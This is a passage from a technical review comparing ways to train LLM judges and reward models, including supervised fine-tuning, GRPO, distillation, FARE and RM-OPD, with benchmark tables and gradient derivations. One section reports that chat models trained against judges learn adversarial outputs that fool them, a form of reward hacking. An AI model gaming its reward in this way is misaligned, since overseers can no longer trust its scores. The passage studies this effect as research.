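| PPE, checkable answers | 60.4 | 71.3 | 76.3 | 65.5 | 73.0 | 75.7 |
| IFBench | 62.2 | 73.7 | 70.3 | 61.3 | 74.3 | 68.9 |
| CodeJudgeBench | 34.5 | 69.8 | 70.8 | 60.8 | 70.0 | 69.3 |
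| RewardBench | 86.0 | 87.7 | 86.7 | 87.0 | 87.9 | 89.1 |
| RM-Bench | 75.3 | 78.0 | 80.8 | 77.9 | 82.2 | 83.7 |
| JudgeBench | 63.9 | 70.5 | 73.7 | 67.5 | 72.6 | 72.0 |
| Mean of these six | 63.7 | 75.2 | 76.4 | 70.0 | 76.7 | 76.5 |
| RewardBench 2 | – | 67.3 | 68.3 | – | 71.6 | 73.4 |

IFBench tests instruction following, CodeJudgeBench tests judgments of code, and RewardBench 2 tests choosing the best response from a list. Xu and colleagues report that Zero gains 1.2 percent over Distill at 4B, which matches the average difference over all seven benchmarks. At 8B, Zero's average lead is only 0.1 points.

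When the judges score each response separately, Zero leads by 1.8 points at 4B and trails by 0.7 at 8B on the first six benchmarks. The paper states that Zero wins on four of the six in this setting, but its table shows six wins at 4B and one at 8B.

The difference between 4B and 8B may not be due to model size, because the 4B model was also released later. Unless the 1.2-point margin holds up in repeated runs, it is safest to assume that the two versions are about equally accurate on average.

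### Where each version does better

The averages hide large differences in both directions. The next table subtracts Distill's accuracy from Zero's.

| Skill | Benchmark | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | PPE (IFEval) | +0.9 | −4.9 |
| | IFBench | −3.4 | −5.4 |
| | RewardBench 2 | −7.5 | −12.5 |
| Safety | RewardBench | −10.7 | −0.2 |
| | RM-Bench | −5.6 | +0.4 |
| | RewardBench 2 | −10.2 | +0.7 |
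| Mathematics | PPE (MATH) | +4.6 | +3.6 |
| | RM-Bench | +6.0 | +2.9 |
| | RewardBench 2 | +8.3 | +11.4 |
| | JudgeBench | +3.7 | −8.4 |

Gemini's examples mostly helped with instruction following and, at 4B, with safety. Without them, the 4B judge scored 78.2 percent on RewardBench's safety section after RL, slightly below the untrained model's 80.1, while Distill scored 88.9. Only about 1,000 of the 26,000 training examples concern safety, so RL had little chance to improve safety judgments. The 8B model was better at safety to begin with and didn't need Gemini's examples for it.

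Starting from distillation also seems to have hurt the judge's accuracy on mathematics and knowledge questions. On PPE's GPQA questions, which test graduate-level science, the 8B Distill judge scored 53.8 percent, below the untrained model (57.3) and Zero (58.5). The order was the same on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test. RL after distillation did not recover the lost accuracy, which may mean the judge kept Gemini's way of checking answers even where its own method worked better.

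Xu and colleagues recommend distillation when the teacher is noticeably better than the student. This fits instruction following, since the teacher, Gemini with code, scores 84.0 percent on PPE's IFEval pairs and the untrained 8B student with code scores 60.8. It doesn't fit programming, where the teacher leads by about 31 points on PPE's MBPP-Plus pairs (85.2 against 54.3) but Zero still beats Distill by 5.6. Evidently, having a much better teacher is not enough if the student can't learn the skill from 10,000 examples.

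The TIR-Judge paper also recommends distillation for teaching correct tool-call formats, but its error rates give little support for this. The 8B Zero judge makes syntax errors in 1.20 percent of cases, compared with 3.65 percent for Distill and 4.95 percent for the untrained model. Other formatting errors occur in under 0.2 percent of cases for both trained judges.

### Stopping before RL

In one ablation, Xu and colleagues trained the judge with rejection-sampled SFT and no RL. They report that it improved only modestly on PPE, IFBench and CodeJudgeBench, while RL produced substantial gains and later rounds improved it further. They conclude that online RL is necessary.

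The quality of the samples probably explains part of this. Giving the untrained 8B model access to code lowered its average on the six benchmarks from 70.0 to 67.1 percent, so its own judgments contain few good examples of using code, and SFT can only reproduce what those judgments contain. After RL, the judge writes better code, so the same supervised method has better samples to train on.

RL also samples many more judgments, roughly 400,000 over two epochs at eight per example, while SFT trains on at most one per prompt. In this ablation, one pass of self-training is a poor substitute for RL, but SFT with repeated sampling and the same budget might close some of the gap.

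A separate control used the same training data but disabled code execution during RL. The judge with code did better on reasoning and instruction following, while the text-only judge did slightly better on chat and safety. So some of TIR-Judge's gain over ordinary judges comes from the tool, and comparing it with J1 or RM-R1 is weak evidence about the training objective.

### When a supervised start helps

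*PersRM-R1* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found a much larger benefit from combining SFT and RL. Its judge reads a sample of a person's writing and picks which of two responses better matches the style. The judge is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained on about 17,200 synthetic pairs, where SFT used rationales from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and RL used GRPO. Of the test sets, CCAT contains news articles, CMCC contains emails, essays and other personal writing, and the last uses genres absent from training.

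| Training | CCAT | CMCC | New genres | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6 | 75.8 | 72.4 | 75.3 |
| SFT only | 86.1 | 87.7 | 82.2 | 85.3 |
| RL only | 83.7 | 84.2 | 80.2 | 82.7 |
| SFT, then RL | 93.8 | 94.6 | 92.3 | 93.6 |

RL removed 30 percent of errors when applied to the untrained model and 56 percent when applied to the SFT judge. Supervised training therefore gave RL a better starting point and also made it more effective. The difference between SFT alone and RL alone is small for tests with 334 and 439 pairs, but the gain from using both is not.

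The better responses in these pairs are other texts by the same author or lightly edited versions of the author's text, while many of the worse ones come from a language model. If Li and colleagues built the test pairs the same way, a judge could score well by recognising machine-written text, which would make the task easier than it sounds. The test pairs also come from only six authors, so the results could change with different authors.

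Li and colleagues argue that without SFT the model can't reason well enough to learn effectively from RL. The untrained model was already right about three quarters of the time, so a shortage of correct verdicts can't explain the RL-only judge's gap. At that accuracy, about 90 percent of groups of eight verdicts contain both right and wrong ones. The SFT rationales may have taught the model to compare styles in more detail, and it wrote longer judgments after SFT. Slow RL training could also explain the gap, since the learning rate was 3e-7, less than a third of TIR-Judge's, and a judge that learns slowly benefits more from starting ahead. Training the RL-only judge for longer would show whether the gap closes.

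In related work, RL alone nearly matched SFT followed by RL. Distillation before RL added only 0.6 points to RM-R1's score on RewardBench. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) trains a model to write out its reasoning and then estimate the expected reward of another model's output. The model's mean squared error was 0.051 with SFT before RL and 0.056 without SFT. Without SFT, the reasoning also started longer and varied a lot in length during training, whereas with SFT its length stayed within a narrow range.

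A supervised start can also save money even when it doesn't improve accuracy. Training the 8B Distill judge took 11 hours on eight H100 GPUs and cost about $340, including $130 for Gemini's judgments. Training Zero took 29 hours and cost about $690, mostly because it went through RL three times.

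## FARE: supervised fine-tuning on the judge's own correct rationales

In the TIR-Judge ablation, one pass of rejection-sampled SFT improved the judge much less than RL did. One pass may be a weak test, because an improved judge can write better training text for the next pass. In *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025; not the Xu who led TIR-Judge) repeated the cycle of sampling and fine-tuning on 2.5 million examples, without RL. Their judges, named FARE, outscore several RL-trained judges but start from stronger models, so the scores alone can't show which training method is better.

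### Self-Taught Evaluators, the earlier form

In *Self-Taught Evaluators*, Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) applied the cycle to Llama-3-70B-Instruct. They took 20,582 WildChat prompts that call for reasoning and had a Mixtral model write a better and a worse response to each, using the altered-prompt method that EvalPlanner and J1 later adopted. In each round, a model wrote 15 judgments of every pair. Wang and colleagues kept one randomly chosen correct judgment per pair, dropped pairs that had none, and fine-tuned the original Llama model on the judgments they kept.

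The RewardBench score rose from 75.4 to 83.9 after one round and to 88.3 after five. The gains were smaller on tests with human labels. Position-consistent accuracy on HelpSteer2 rose from 56.5 to 60.6 percent, and agreement with humans on MT-Bench rose from 77.8 to 78.9 percent.

Mixtral wrote the judgments for round 1, and the previous round's judge wrote them for each later round. Rounds 1 and 2 both start from the same Llama model and draw on the same pairs, so the 2.1-point rise between them gives a rough comparison of teacher-written and self-written rationales. It is only rough because the training set probably grew as the judge found correct verdicts on more pairs, and because the round 2 rationales came from a judge that had just learned to imitate Mixtral.

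### The FARE training loop

FARE keeps the idea but uses new examples in every round and continues from the current judge instead of restarting. One round goes as follows:

1. Xu and colleagues draw a batch of unseen examples, 50,000 for the 8B judge or 250,000 for the 20B judge.
2. The current judge writes four judgments of each example.
3. They keep one correct judgment at random and discard the example if all four are wrong.
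4. They delete the rationale from a fixed share of the kept judgments (40 percent at 8B, 60 percent at 20B) and change the prompt to ask for a verdict only.
5. They sort the examples so that those with four correct judgments come first.
6. The judge trains on them by SFT and moves on to the next batch.

One pass over the data takes about 50 rounds at 8B and 10 at 20B, and the judge generates about 10 million judgments. Because of step 4, around half of the training is answer-only SFT, which is intended to give the verdict more weight in the loss. An example is used only if the judge reached the labelled verdict at least once in four attempts, which probably removes some mislabelled examples.

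In about a third of the examples, the judge compares two responses. In the others, it looks for the faulty step in a mathematical solution, checks an answer with or without a reference, or scores a single response. About 1.4 million examples come from existing collections, including HelpSteer, HH-RLHF and OffsetBias. For most of the rest, Xu and colleagues took questions with known answers, sampled up to 20 responses to each from a pool of 12 models, and graded the responses. They also inserted errors into correct tool calls.

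The larger judge starts from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, which uses 3.6 billion of its parameters for each token. The smaller one starts from Qwen3-8B-Base, because Xu and colleagues found the finished Qwen3-8B model over-trained and hard to improve. They first fine-tuned the base model on correct judgments from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, so the 8B judge started with a teacher even though they present the method as a way to avoid teachers.

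The FARE paper avoids RL on the grounds that it takes too much compute and time to scale to millions of examples and that its pipelines are brittle. It adds that earlier attempts at long RL runs covered only 1.5-billion-parameter models and needed ad hoc fixes such as resetting the reference model. It also avoids teacher-written rationales, because these differ from what the judge would write and because the results depend heavily on the choice of teacher. None of this implies that RL would produce a less accurate judge, and the paper doesn't train one for comparison.

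### FARE against RL-trained judges

No RL-trained judge in the FARE comparisons shares both FARE's base model and its training data, so the table includes the starting models. The Llama and J1 scores come from the J1 paper.

| Model | Training examples | JudgeBench | PPE, checkable answers | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | none | 32.3 | 54.7 | 54.0 |
| J1, 8B (RL) | 22,000 | 42.0 | 59.2 | 73.4 |
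| Qwen3-8B-Base after the teacher's judgments | one round | 48.3 | 60.5 | 78.1 |
| FARE-8B | 2.5 million | 55.7 | 63.8 | 79.2 |
| Llama 70B | none | 48.6 | 65.7 | 69.5 |
| J1, 70B (RL) | 22,000 | 60.0 | 72.9 | 82.7 |
| gpt-oss-20B | none | 59.4 | 71.7 | 89.9 |
| FARE-20B | 2.5 million | 64.3 | 74.4 | 90.5 |

FARE-20B beats J1's 70B judge on JudgeBench, PPE and RM-Bench. But its starting model, gpt-oss-20B, nearly matched that judge on JudgeBench and PPE before FARE training and was already 7.2 points ahead on RM-Bench. At 8B, FARE's starting Qwen model also led J1 on all three benchmarks before the first FARE round. FARE-8B outscores RM-R1's 14B judge on JudgeBench (55.7 against 46.9) and roughly ties with it on the other two, but these judges also differ in base model and data.

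J1's judges improved on their starting models at least as much as FARE's did. On JudgeBench, J1 removed 14 percent of the starting model's errors at 8B and 22 percent at 70B, while FARE removed 14 percent at 8B and 12 percent at 20B. On RM-Bench, J1 removed over 40 percent at both sizes and FARE about 5 percent. FARE's high scores are therefore poor evidence against RL. These results don't prove RL is better either, because a weak starting model has more errors that are easy to fix, such as a strong preference for one position.

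Without judge training or long reasoning, the finished Qwen3-8B model scores slightly higher than FARE-8B on PPE (64.8) and RM-Bench (79.9). Xu and colleagues had rejected this model as a starting point. FARE-8B outperforms it mainly on other tasks. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a judge can find the first error in a mathematical solution, FARE-8B scores 63.5 and Qwen3-8B 56.7. StepWiser-7B, an RL-trained judge specialised for this task, scores 61.9. On When2Call, which tests decisions about tool use, FARE-8B scores 80.3 percent and RM-R1's 14B judge 19.9 percent, below the 25 percent expected from guessing. This gap reflects the training data, since FARE's includes preference pairs from When2Call and RM-R1's has no tool-use data.

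FARE gives more direct evidence on order effects. Averaged over five pairwise benchmarks, the share of pairs that received the same verdict in both orders rose from 72.6 to 82.3 percent for the 8B model and from 77.8 to 82.9 percent for the 20B model. Position-consistent accuracy on JudgeBench also rose, so the judges did not just become consistently wrong. FARE's training does not reward consistency, and the improvement came gradually as the models trained on more data. With enough examples, a supervised judge can evidently become much less sensitive to order.

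### When the rationale doesn't help

Because FARE trains on judgments with and without rationales, Xu and colleagues could test the same judge both ways. FARE-8B scored higher without a rationale on all five pairwise benchmarks, with an average of 69.2 compared with 66.0 when it wrote one. Its ProcessBench score barely changed.

Unlike the 8B judge, FARE-20B generally scored lower without a rationale or the hidden reasoning that precedes it. Its score fell by 5.5 points on PPE, 5.0 on RM-Bench and 11.1 on ProcessBench, although it rose by 12.4 on When2Call. The two judges may differ because OpenAI had already trained FARE-20B's base model, gpt-oss-20B, to reason before answering.

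At 8B, the large supervised run produced a judge whose rationales don't improve its pairwise verdicts. This fits the UltraFeedback results and *Think-J*'s results for Qwen, where answer-only SFT did better than SFT on the judge's own correct rationales. If RL has an advantage at this size, it may be in producing rationales that improve the verdict. Running the same test on an RL-trained judge that was also trained to give verdicts without rationales would help check this.

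### Why the method is close to GRPO

For a given prompt, let $p$ be the probability that the judge reaches the correct verdict. The probability of any one correct judgment $j$ is $p$ times its share among the correct judgments:

$$\pi_\theta(j \mid c) = p \cdot \pi_\theta(j \mid c, \text{right})$$

Taking logarithms and differentiating gives

$$\nabla \log \pi_\theta(j \mid c) = \nabla \log p + \nabla \log \pi_\theta(j \mid c, \text{right})$$

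The first term is the same for every correct judgment. The second changes how the judge divides its probability among different correct judgments, which includes their wording. If the judge has just written $j$ itself, the second term averages to zero, because the gradient of a log-probability always averages to zero over samples from the same distribution. So SFT on fresh correct judgments, with equal weight for each prompt, follows on average

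$$\nabla \log p = \frac{1}{p}\,\nabla p$$

By the formula that Bay and Yearick prove, GRPO's update is the standard deviation of the rewards times the difference between the average gradients of correct and incorrect judgments. For a large group this equals

$$\sqrt{p(1-p)}\left(\frac{\nabla p}{p} + \frac{\nabla p}{1-p}\right) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}\,\nabla p$$

On a single prompt, both methods therefore update the model in the direction that raises accuracy fastest and differ only in scale. A method that maximised average accuracy would have a scale of 1 on every prompt.

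| $p$ | SFT on correct samples, $1/p$ | Same, four samples as in FARE | GRPO, large group | GRPO, groups of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4.00 | 2.73 | 2.31 | 2.03 |
| 0.75 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 2.31 | 2.03 |
| 0.95 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 4.59 | 2.47 |

FARE discards a prompt when all four judgments are wrong, so the third column multiplies the scale by $1-(1-p)^4$. The last column adjusts for groups of eight in which all verdicts agree.

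The learning rate can change the overall size of the updates, so the ratios within a column matter more than the absolute values. SFT gives a prompt with $p = 0.25$ three times the scale of one with $p = 0.75$, and GRPO treats the two equally. Rejection-sampled SFT thus emphasises prompts that the judge usually gets wrong. Compared with SFT, GRPO puts more of its effort into prompts that the judge usually gets right. (GRPO still changes the log-odds of a correct verdict most when $p$ is near 0.5, because $\nabla p$ itself shrinks near 0 and 1.)

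Emphasizing hard prompts is risky when labels are noisy. If the judge agrees with a label only 5 percent of the time, the ideal SFT scale is 20, but with four samples it is only 3.7 because usually none of them agrees with the label. With the 15 samples that Wang and colleagues used, it is 10.7. Sampling more judgments helps the judge learn from hard prompts, but it also makes the judge more likely to learn from wrong labels.

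*F-GRPO* (2026) changes these weights directly, multiplying GRPO's update on each prompt by $(1-\hat{p})^\gamma$, where $\hat{p}$ is the share of correct samples. With $\gamma = 0.5$ and a large group, the scale becomes $1/\sqrt{p}$, or 2.00, 1.15 and 1.03 for the three rows of the table. This gives more weight to prompts with fewer correct samples, as SFT does, but less strongly.

### Where the two methods come apart

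A single SFT update is noisier than a GRPO update, even when both have the same average direction. Suppose a judge samples eight judgments, six correct and two wrong, and opens five of the correct ones and both wrong ones by praising the longer response. The habit is more common in the wrong judgments, so GRPO makes it less likely. FARE keeps one correct judgment at random, and five times out of six that judgment contains the habit, so SFT makes it more likely. Over many prompts, the rarer updates that make the habit less likely are large enough to outweigh the others, but only if the judgments are always sampled from the current judge. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) describes the same difference, with SFT copying the accepted text whole and GRPO comparing it with failures on the same prompt.

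GRPO has a similar problem when correct samples are rare. According to *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026), when only one output in a group is correct, the update is noisy because it depends on that output alone. FARE always trains on one output per prompt, so it has to average out the noise over more prompts.

The derivation holds only for the first update after sampling. With 128 examples per update, FARE can make up to 390 updates at 8B, and nearly 2,000 at 20B, before the judge generates new text. As the judge moves away from the version that generated the judgments, the second term no longer averages to zero and pulls the judge back towards that version's wording. In Self-Taught Evaluators, after the first round, the derivation doesn't hold even for the first update, because the previous judge generates the text while training restarts from the original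 Llama.

It also fails for rationales written by another model. A teacher divides its probability among correct judgments differently than the judge does, so the second term trains the judge to write like the teacher. Distillation is therefore not close to RL in the way rejection-sampled SFT is, even though both kinds of fine-tuning use the same loss.

*RL in Name Only?* (2025) argues that GRPO amounts to a modified SFT on a model's own outputs. Its version of SFT raises the likelihood of correct outputs, lowers that of incorrect ones, and skips groups whose outputs are all correct or all incorrect. This version performed about as well as GRPO and was more stable. By that account, FARE and GRPO differ mainly in whether they use wrong judgments and how often they sample.

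### Evidence from mathematics

To support their choice of SFT, Xu and colleagues cite *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025), which compares SFT and RL methods on mathematics problems. Xiong and colleagues used the same set of prompts for every method and tuned each method's settings separately. RAFT is their name for repeated rejection-sampled SFT. RAFT++ adds the probability ratios and clipping that GRPO uses to correct for stale samples. Reinforce is a basic RL method that rewards correct answers with +1 and wrong ones with −1. The table gives average accuracy on three benchmarks.

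| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| Iterative DPO | 48.8 | – |
| Reinforce | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| Reinforce without all-right and all-wrong prompts | 56.4 | 28.5 |

RAFT achieved 88 percent of GRPO's gain on Qwen and 84 percent on Llama, while RAFT++ achieved 99 and 95 percent. RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, but slowed after about 100 iterations and fell behind. Xiong and colleagues attribute the slowdown to a rapid drop in entropy, which measures how varied the model's outputs are. Training only on correct answers made the model repeat itself, so it stopped finding new ways to solve problems. Looser clipping, which keeps the outputs more varied, improved RAFT++ late in training.

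In another experiment, they added features of GRPO to Reinforce, separately and in combination. Skipping prompts with only wrong answers accounted for most of GRPO's advantage over Reinforce, and dividing by the standard deviation added little. Since that division creates GRPO's weighting of prompts, the differences in the scale table may matter less in practice than how well a method uses wrong answers.

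These results only partly support FARE. Like RAFT, FARE uses plain SFT, not the corrected version that nearly tied with GRPO. RAFT also drew new samples after every 1,024 prompts, while FARE does so only after every 50,000 or 250,000.

Lucky guesses are also more common in judging than in mathematics, where a correct answer usually means the reasoning was sound. SFT trains the judge to imitate the rationales behind those guesses. GRPO rewards them too, but it penalises similar rationales when they lead to a wrong judgment. This may explain why *Generative Reward Models* and *Think-J* found larger benefits from training on wrong judgments than Xiong and colleagues found from training on wrong answers.

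The counting experiment in *Is it RL or Data?* is less favourable to SFT, since three rounds with fresh samples closed little of the gap to GRPO. SFT also scored 2.7 points lower with a curated set of prompts than with the full set of mixed difficulty, contrary to the prediction registered before training. FARE-8B goes through far more than three rounds, so it might close more of the gap, but no one has run GRPO on FARE's data to measure it.

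### On-policy distillation

A teacher can also give feedback on rationales the student writes, a method called on-policy distillation. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) defines this method as training on the student's own text, whatever form the feedback takes. A judge trained this way still learns from its own writing, which is the main advantage of FARE and GRPO, and the teacher's feedback adds information that a verdict reward lacks.

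Su, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *RM-OPD*, trained judges this way on 74,000 preference pairs about mathematics, code and safety. They first used GRPO to train three specialist judges, one per subject. A new judge, starting from the same base model, then wrote its own judgments, and the specialist for that subject rated every token. The advantage of token $t$ is

$$a_t = \log q(j_t) - \log \pi_\theta(j_t)$$

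where $q$ is the specialist's probability for the token, and a limit prevents extreme values. If the judge gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the specialist gives it 0.1, the advantage is −1.6. If the specialist gives it 0.8, the advantage is +0.5. A weak step in a judgment can thus count against the judge even when the verdict is right, and prompts with unanimous verdicts still provide a signal.

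The baseline uses GRPO to train the same base models on the same pairs, with the three subjects mixed together. The scores cover only the benchmark sections on those subjects.

| Judge | RM-Bench | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | JudgeBench | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 65.1 | 77.2 | 54.8 | 57.9 | 63.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mixed GRPO | 70.1 | 89.1 | 61.6 | 57.8 | 69.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, on-policy distillation | 71.6 | 91.5 | 69.1 | 69.3 | 75.4 |
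| Qwen2.5-7B, specialists | 72.6 | 92.0 | 73.8 | 69.7 | 77.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B, untrained | 72.5 | 81.8 | 45.3 | 58.6 | 64.5 |
| DeepSeek 7B, mixed GRPO | 78.7 | 89.5 | 68.6 | 69.0 | 76.5 |
| DeepSeek 7B, on-policy distillation | 81.3 | 91.6 | 74.7 | 73.1 | 80.2 |

On-policy distillation beats mixed GRPO by 5.7 points on Qwen and 3.7 on DeepSeek. The largest single gap, on JudgeBench with Qwen, is weaker evidence than its size suggests because, judging by the scores, it was measured on only about 160 test pairs.

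Two additions account for much of the lead. Su and colleagues gave the specialists written criteria for each subject, which raised the DeepSeek judge's average on 12 benchmark sections by 1.7 points. They also rebalanced the three subjects, because mathematics made up 63 percent of the generated tokens and safety only 15 percent. Removing the rebalancing lowered the score by 1.9 points. The two effects may overlap and the set of sections differs slightly, but together they are about as large as the lead over mixed GRPO on DeepSeek. The GRPO baseline had neither addition, though it could also have used rebalancing. The distilled judge also benefited from two training stages, since each pair first helped to train a specialist.

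On the same 12 sections, the distilled DeepSeek judge averaged 79.5 and the specialists 79.1. Su and colleagues say the distilled judge surpassed its teachers, but the margin is so small that it is safer to call it a tie. The method therefore seems to combine what three judges learned through RL into one judge, so it still depends on RL. Training a student with SFT on the specialists' written judgments would show whether it matters that the student writes the text it is trained on.

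Results outside the three subjects are mixed. On two RMB tests where judges choose the best of several pieces of writing, distillation beat mixed GRPO by 5.3 and 6.8 points. When the judges compared pairs of creative texts, mixed GRPO did better, scoring 67.7 percent to distillation's 65.0.

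## A stronger judge as teacher: verdict reward, rationales and robustness

A teacher can also give much less feedback than the token ratings of on-policy distillation, such as one score per response. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the scores are enough. They used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as a gold-standard judge, whose scores counted as correct, and trained small Qwen3 judges to agree with it. Because gpt-oss-120b is an open-weight model that shows its reasoning, they could give the reasoning to some judges and withhold it from others.

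### Three ways to learn from the gold judge

The gold judge gave whole-number scores from 0 to 9 to about 164,000 responses from Tulu 3, an open collection of preference data. The small judges learned from these scores in different ways:

- The non-reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned by answer-only SFT to output the score.
- The distilled judges, with up to 8 billion parameters, first learned by SFT to imitate the gold judge's reasoning and score, and then went through GRPO.
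- The RL-only judges, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, went straight to GRPO. They wrote their own reasoning and learned only from the gold scores.

If the gold score is $s$ and the judge's score is $\hat{s}$, the GRPO reward is

$$r = 1 - \frac{(\hat{s}-s)^2}{81}$$

or −1 if the output contains no valid score. Liu and colleagues measured agreement with the gold judge on 738 new examples using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 100 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. They also used the judges to train chat models and had the gold judge score the results. The last column of the table describes those scores late in training.

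| Judge | Training | Agreement | Gold score of models trained against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | none | 41.7 | – |
| 14B, no reasoning | answer-only SFT | 87.8 | collapses |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | answer-only SFT | 89.7 | collapses |
| 4B, reasoning | RL only | 85.1 | collapses |
| 4B, reasoning | distillation, then RL | 85.9 | high |
| 8B, reasoning | RL only | 86.0 | collapses |
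| 8B, reasoning | distillation, then RL | 89.3 | high |
| 8B, reasoning | distillation from medium-length reasoning | 86.0 | in between |
| 8B, reasoning | distillation from short reasoning | 79.9 | mostly poor |

The gold judge wrote the rubrics in the third row, one per prompt. The distilled 8B judge writes about 980 tokens of reasoning, compared with 200 for the medium version and 43 for the short one.

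Distillation before RL raised agreement by 0.8 points at 4B and 3.4 points at 8B. The 4B gain is too small to matter on 738 examples. In a smaller experiment with pairwise verdicts, the 8B judge that reasoned agreed with the gold judge on 94.8 percent of pairs, compared with 90.0 percent for the one that didn't reason.

### What the RL stage did

After distillation, GRPO mainly fixed formatting. Between 5 and 10 percent of the distilled judges' outputs were unusable, for example because they repeated the same text without stopping, and GRPO reduced that share to under 1 percent.

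The reward helps explain why. Suppose that four of eight judgments give the gold score exactly, three are one point off, and one has no valid score. The rewards are 1, 0.988 and −1, and the advantages are

$$A_{\text{exact}} \approx +0.39 \qquad A_{\text{one off}} \approx +0.37 \qquad A_{\text{invalid}} \approx -2.65$$

When a group contains an invalid output, the update barely distinguishes an exact score from a near miss. If 5 to 10 percent of outputs are invalid, 34 to 57 percent of groups of eight contain at least one, so much of the early training goes into correcting the format. Once the invalid outputs are gone, the difference between exact scores and near misses has its full effect on the update.

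RL used a lot of compute to fix formatting. Based on the training times Liu and colleagues report, distillation took roughly 160 to 240 GPU-hours and RL roughly 640 to 1,280, not counting the compute used to generate the gold judge's reasoning.

### Agreement did not predict robustness

When a chat model trains against a judge, it learns to produce whatever the judge overrates. Liu and colleagues trained three small chat models for up to 1,200 steps. The models trained against non-reasoning judges mostly got the top score from those judges, while the gold judge rated them lower and lower. Larger non-reasoning judges only delayed this. Models trained against the RL-only judges showed the same pattern, but the gold judge gave high ratings to models trained against the distilled 4B and 8B judges. With the distilled 1.7B judge, the gold score still fell in the end.

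Differences in agreement with the gold judge can't explain these results. The distilled 4B judge agreed with the gold judge less often than the 14B judge trained by answer-only SFT did, yet only the 4B judge led to high gold scores. The 14B judge with rubrics had the highest agreement in the table but didn't lead to high gold scores either.

However, the policies (the chat models) trained against reasoning judges scored well partly by producing adversarial outputs that also fooled the gold judge. A high gold score therefore shows that the small judge rewards the same things as its teacher, including some that neither should. A judge that learned to reason like the gold judge probably shares many of its weaknesses, while an RL-only judge probably has more weaknesses of its own. The experiment is good evidence that distillation copies the teacher more fully, but weaker evidence that it makes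 a judge hard to fool.

### Does a verdict reward suffice?

Liu and colleagues conclude that access to the gold judge's reasoning is essential, which is too strong for agreement on familiar data, where the RL-only 4B judge nearly matched the distilled one. But the RL-only judges clearly fell short at reproducing the gold judge's scores on the unusual responses that appear during training. A static benchmark could easily miss this, so the small benefit of distillation before RL in RM-R1's RewardBench results doesn't settle how useful distillation is.

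The ablation doesn't show that the reasoning had to come from the gold judge. Rejection-sampled SFT on Qwen3's own reasoning, or distillation from a different reasoning model, would test whether any supervised start helps. Liu and colleagues don't report training a chat model against a judge that had only been distilled, so we can't tell whether the RL stage contributed to robustness beyond fixing the format.

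The setting also favours distillation more than most settings do, because the same model wrote the reasoning and the labels and also did the final evaluation. Human preferences come with no hidden reasoning to copy. J1's judges improved a great deal with a verdict reward alone, but its benchmarks don't test what happens when another model trains against the judge.

### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

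A judge that reaches the right verdict by luck or by a shortcut still earns the full verdict reward. In one example, the user wants short ads of at most 100 characters for a game called Tips. Human experts preferred the second response for four reasons, including that the first never names the game and exceeds the limit. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini also picked the second response. Three of o3's reasons matched the experts', but none of o3-mini's did, because it praised the emoji and the label "Under 100 Characters" without checking the length.

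The example comes from *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often correct verdicts come with flawed critiques by comparing judges' critiques with human ones. The share was typically 20 to 30 percent, but it was 44 percent for a 7B RM-R1 judge. The mismatch was rare on mathematics problems, where lucky guesses are less common.

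A verdict reward does favour sound reasoning if sound reasoning is right more often, but the pressure can be weak. Suppose half of a judge's rationales are sound, and that sound ones lead to the right verdict 80 percent of the time and unsound ones 70 percent. With a large GRPO group, the mean verdict reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.433, so the average advantages are

$$\bar{A}_{\text{sound}} = \frac{0.80-0.75}{0.433} \approx +0.12 \qquad \bar{A}_{\text{unsound}} = \frac{0.70-0.75}{0.433} \approx -0.12$$

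If the reward also requires a sound rationale, its mean is 0.40, its standard deviation is 0.49, and the average advantages are +0.82 for sound rationales and −0.82 for unsound ones. The pressure towards soundness is then seven times stronger, provided the soundness check is reliable.

### Rewards that check the rationale

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, trained Qwen3 judges with one of two rewards and kept the other settings the same. One reward depended only on the verdict. The other gave 1 point only if the verdict was right and a second model, gpt-oss-120b, rated the rationale as capturing the main reasons in a reference rationale. Gemini-3-Pro wrote the references. For HelpSteer3, a human preference dataset, it combined the annotators' written comments. For pairs with only a label, it wrote a justification of the label.

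The table gives accuracy and, in brackets, the share of correct verdicts whose rationale failed the check. Gemini-3-Pro did the checking for these tests.

| Judge | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE, human preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, untrained | 72.9 (45.8) | 82.7 (24.6) | 62.2 (45.2) |
| 8B, verdict reward | 72.9 (44.6) | 89.2 (25.9) | 63.7 (47.4) |
| 8B, verdict and rationale | 73.1 (34.6) | 89.8 (21.7) | 63.6 (34.9) |
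| 14B, untrained | 74.1 (40.0) | 87.9 (20.1) | 65.2 (36.9) |
| 14B, verdict reward | 75.5 (46.9) | 88.1 (29.0) | 65.7 (45.7) |
| 14B, verdict and rationale | 76.3 (29.2) | 92.0 (14.6) | 65.7 (26.9) |

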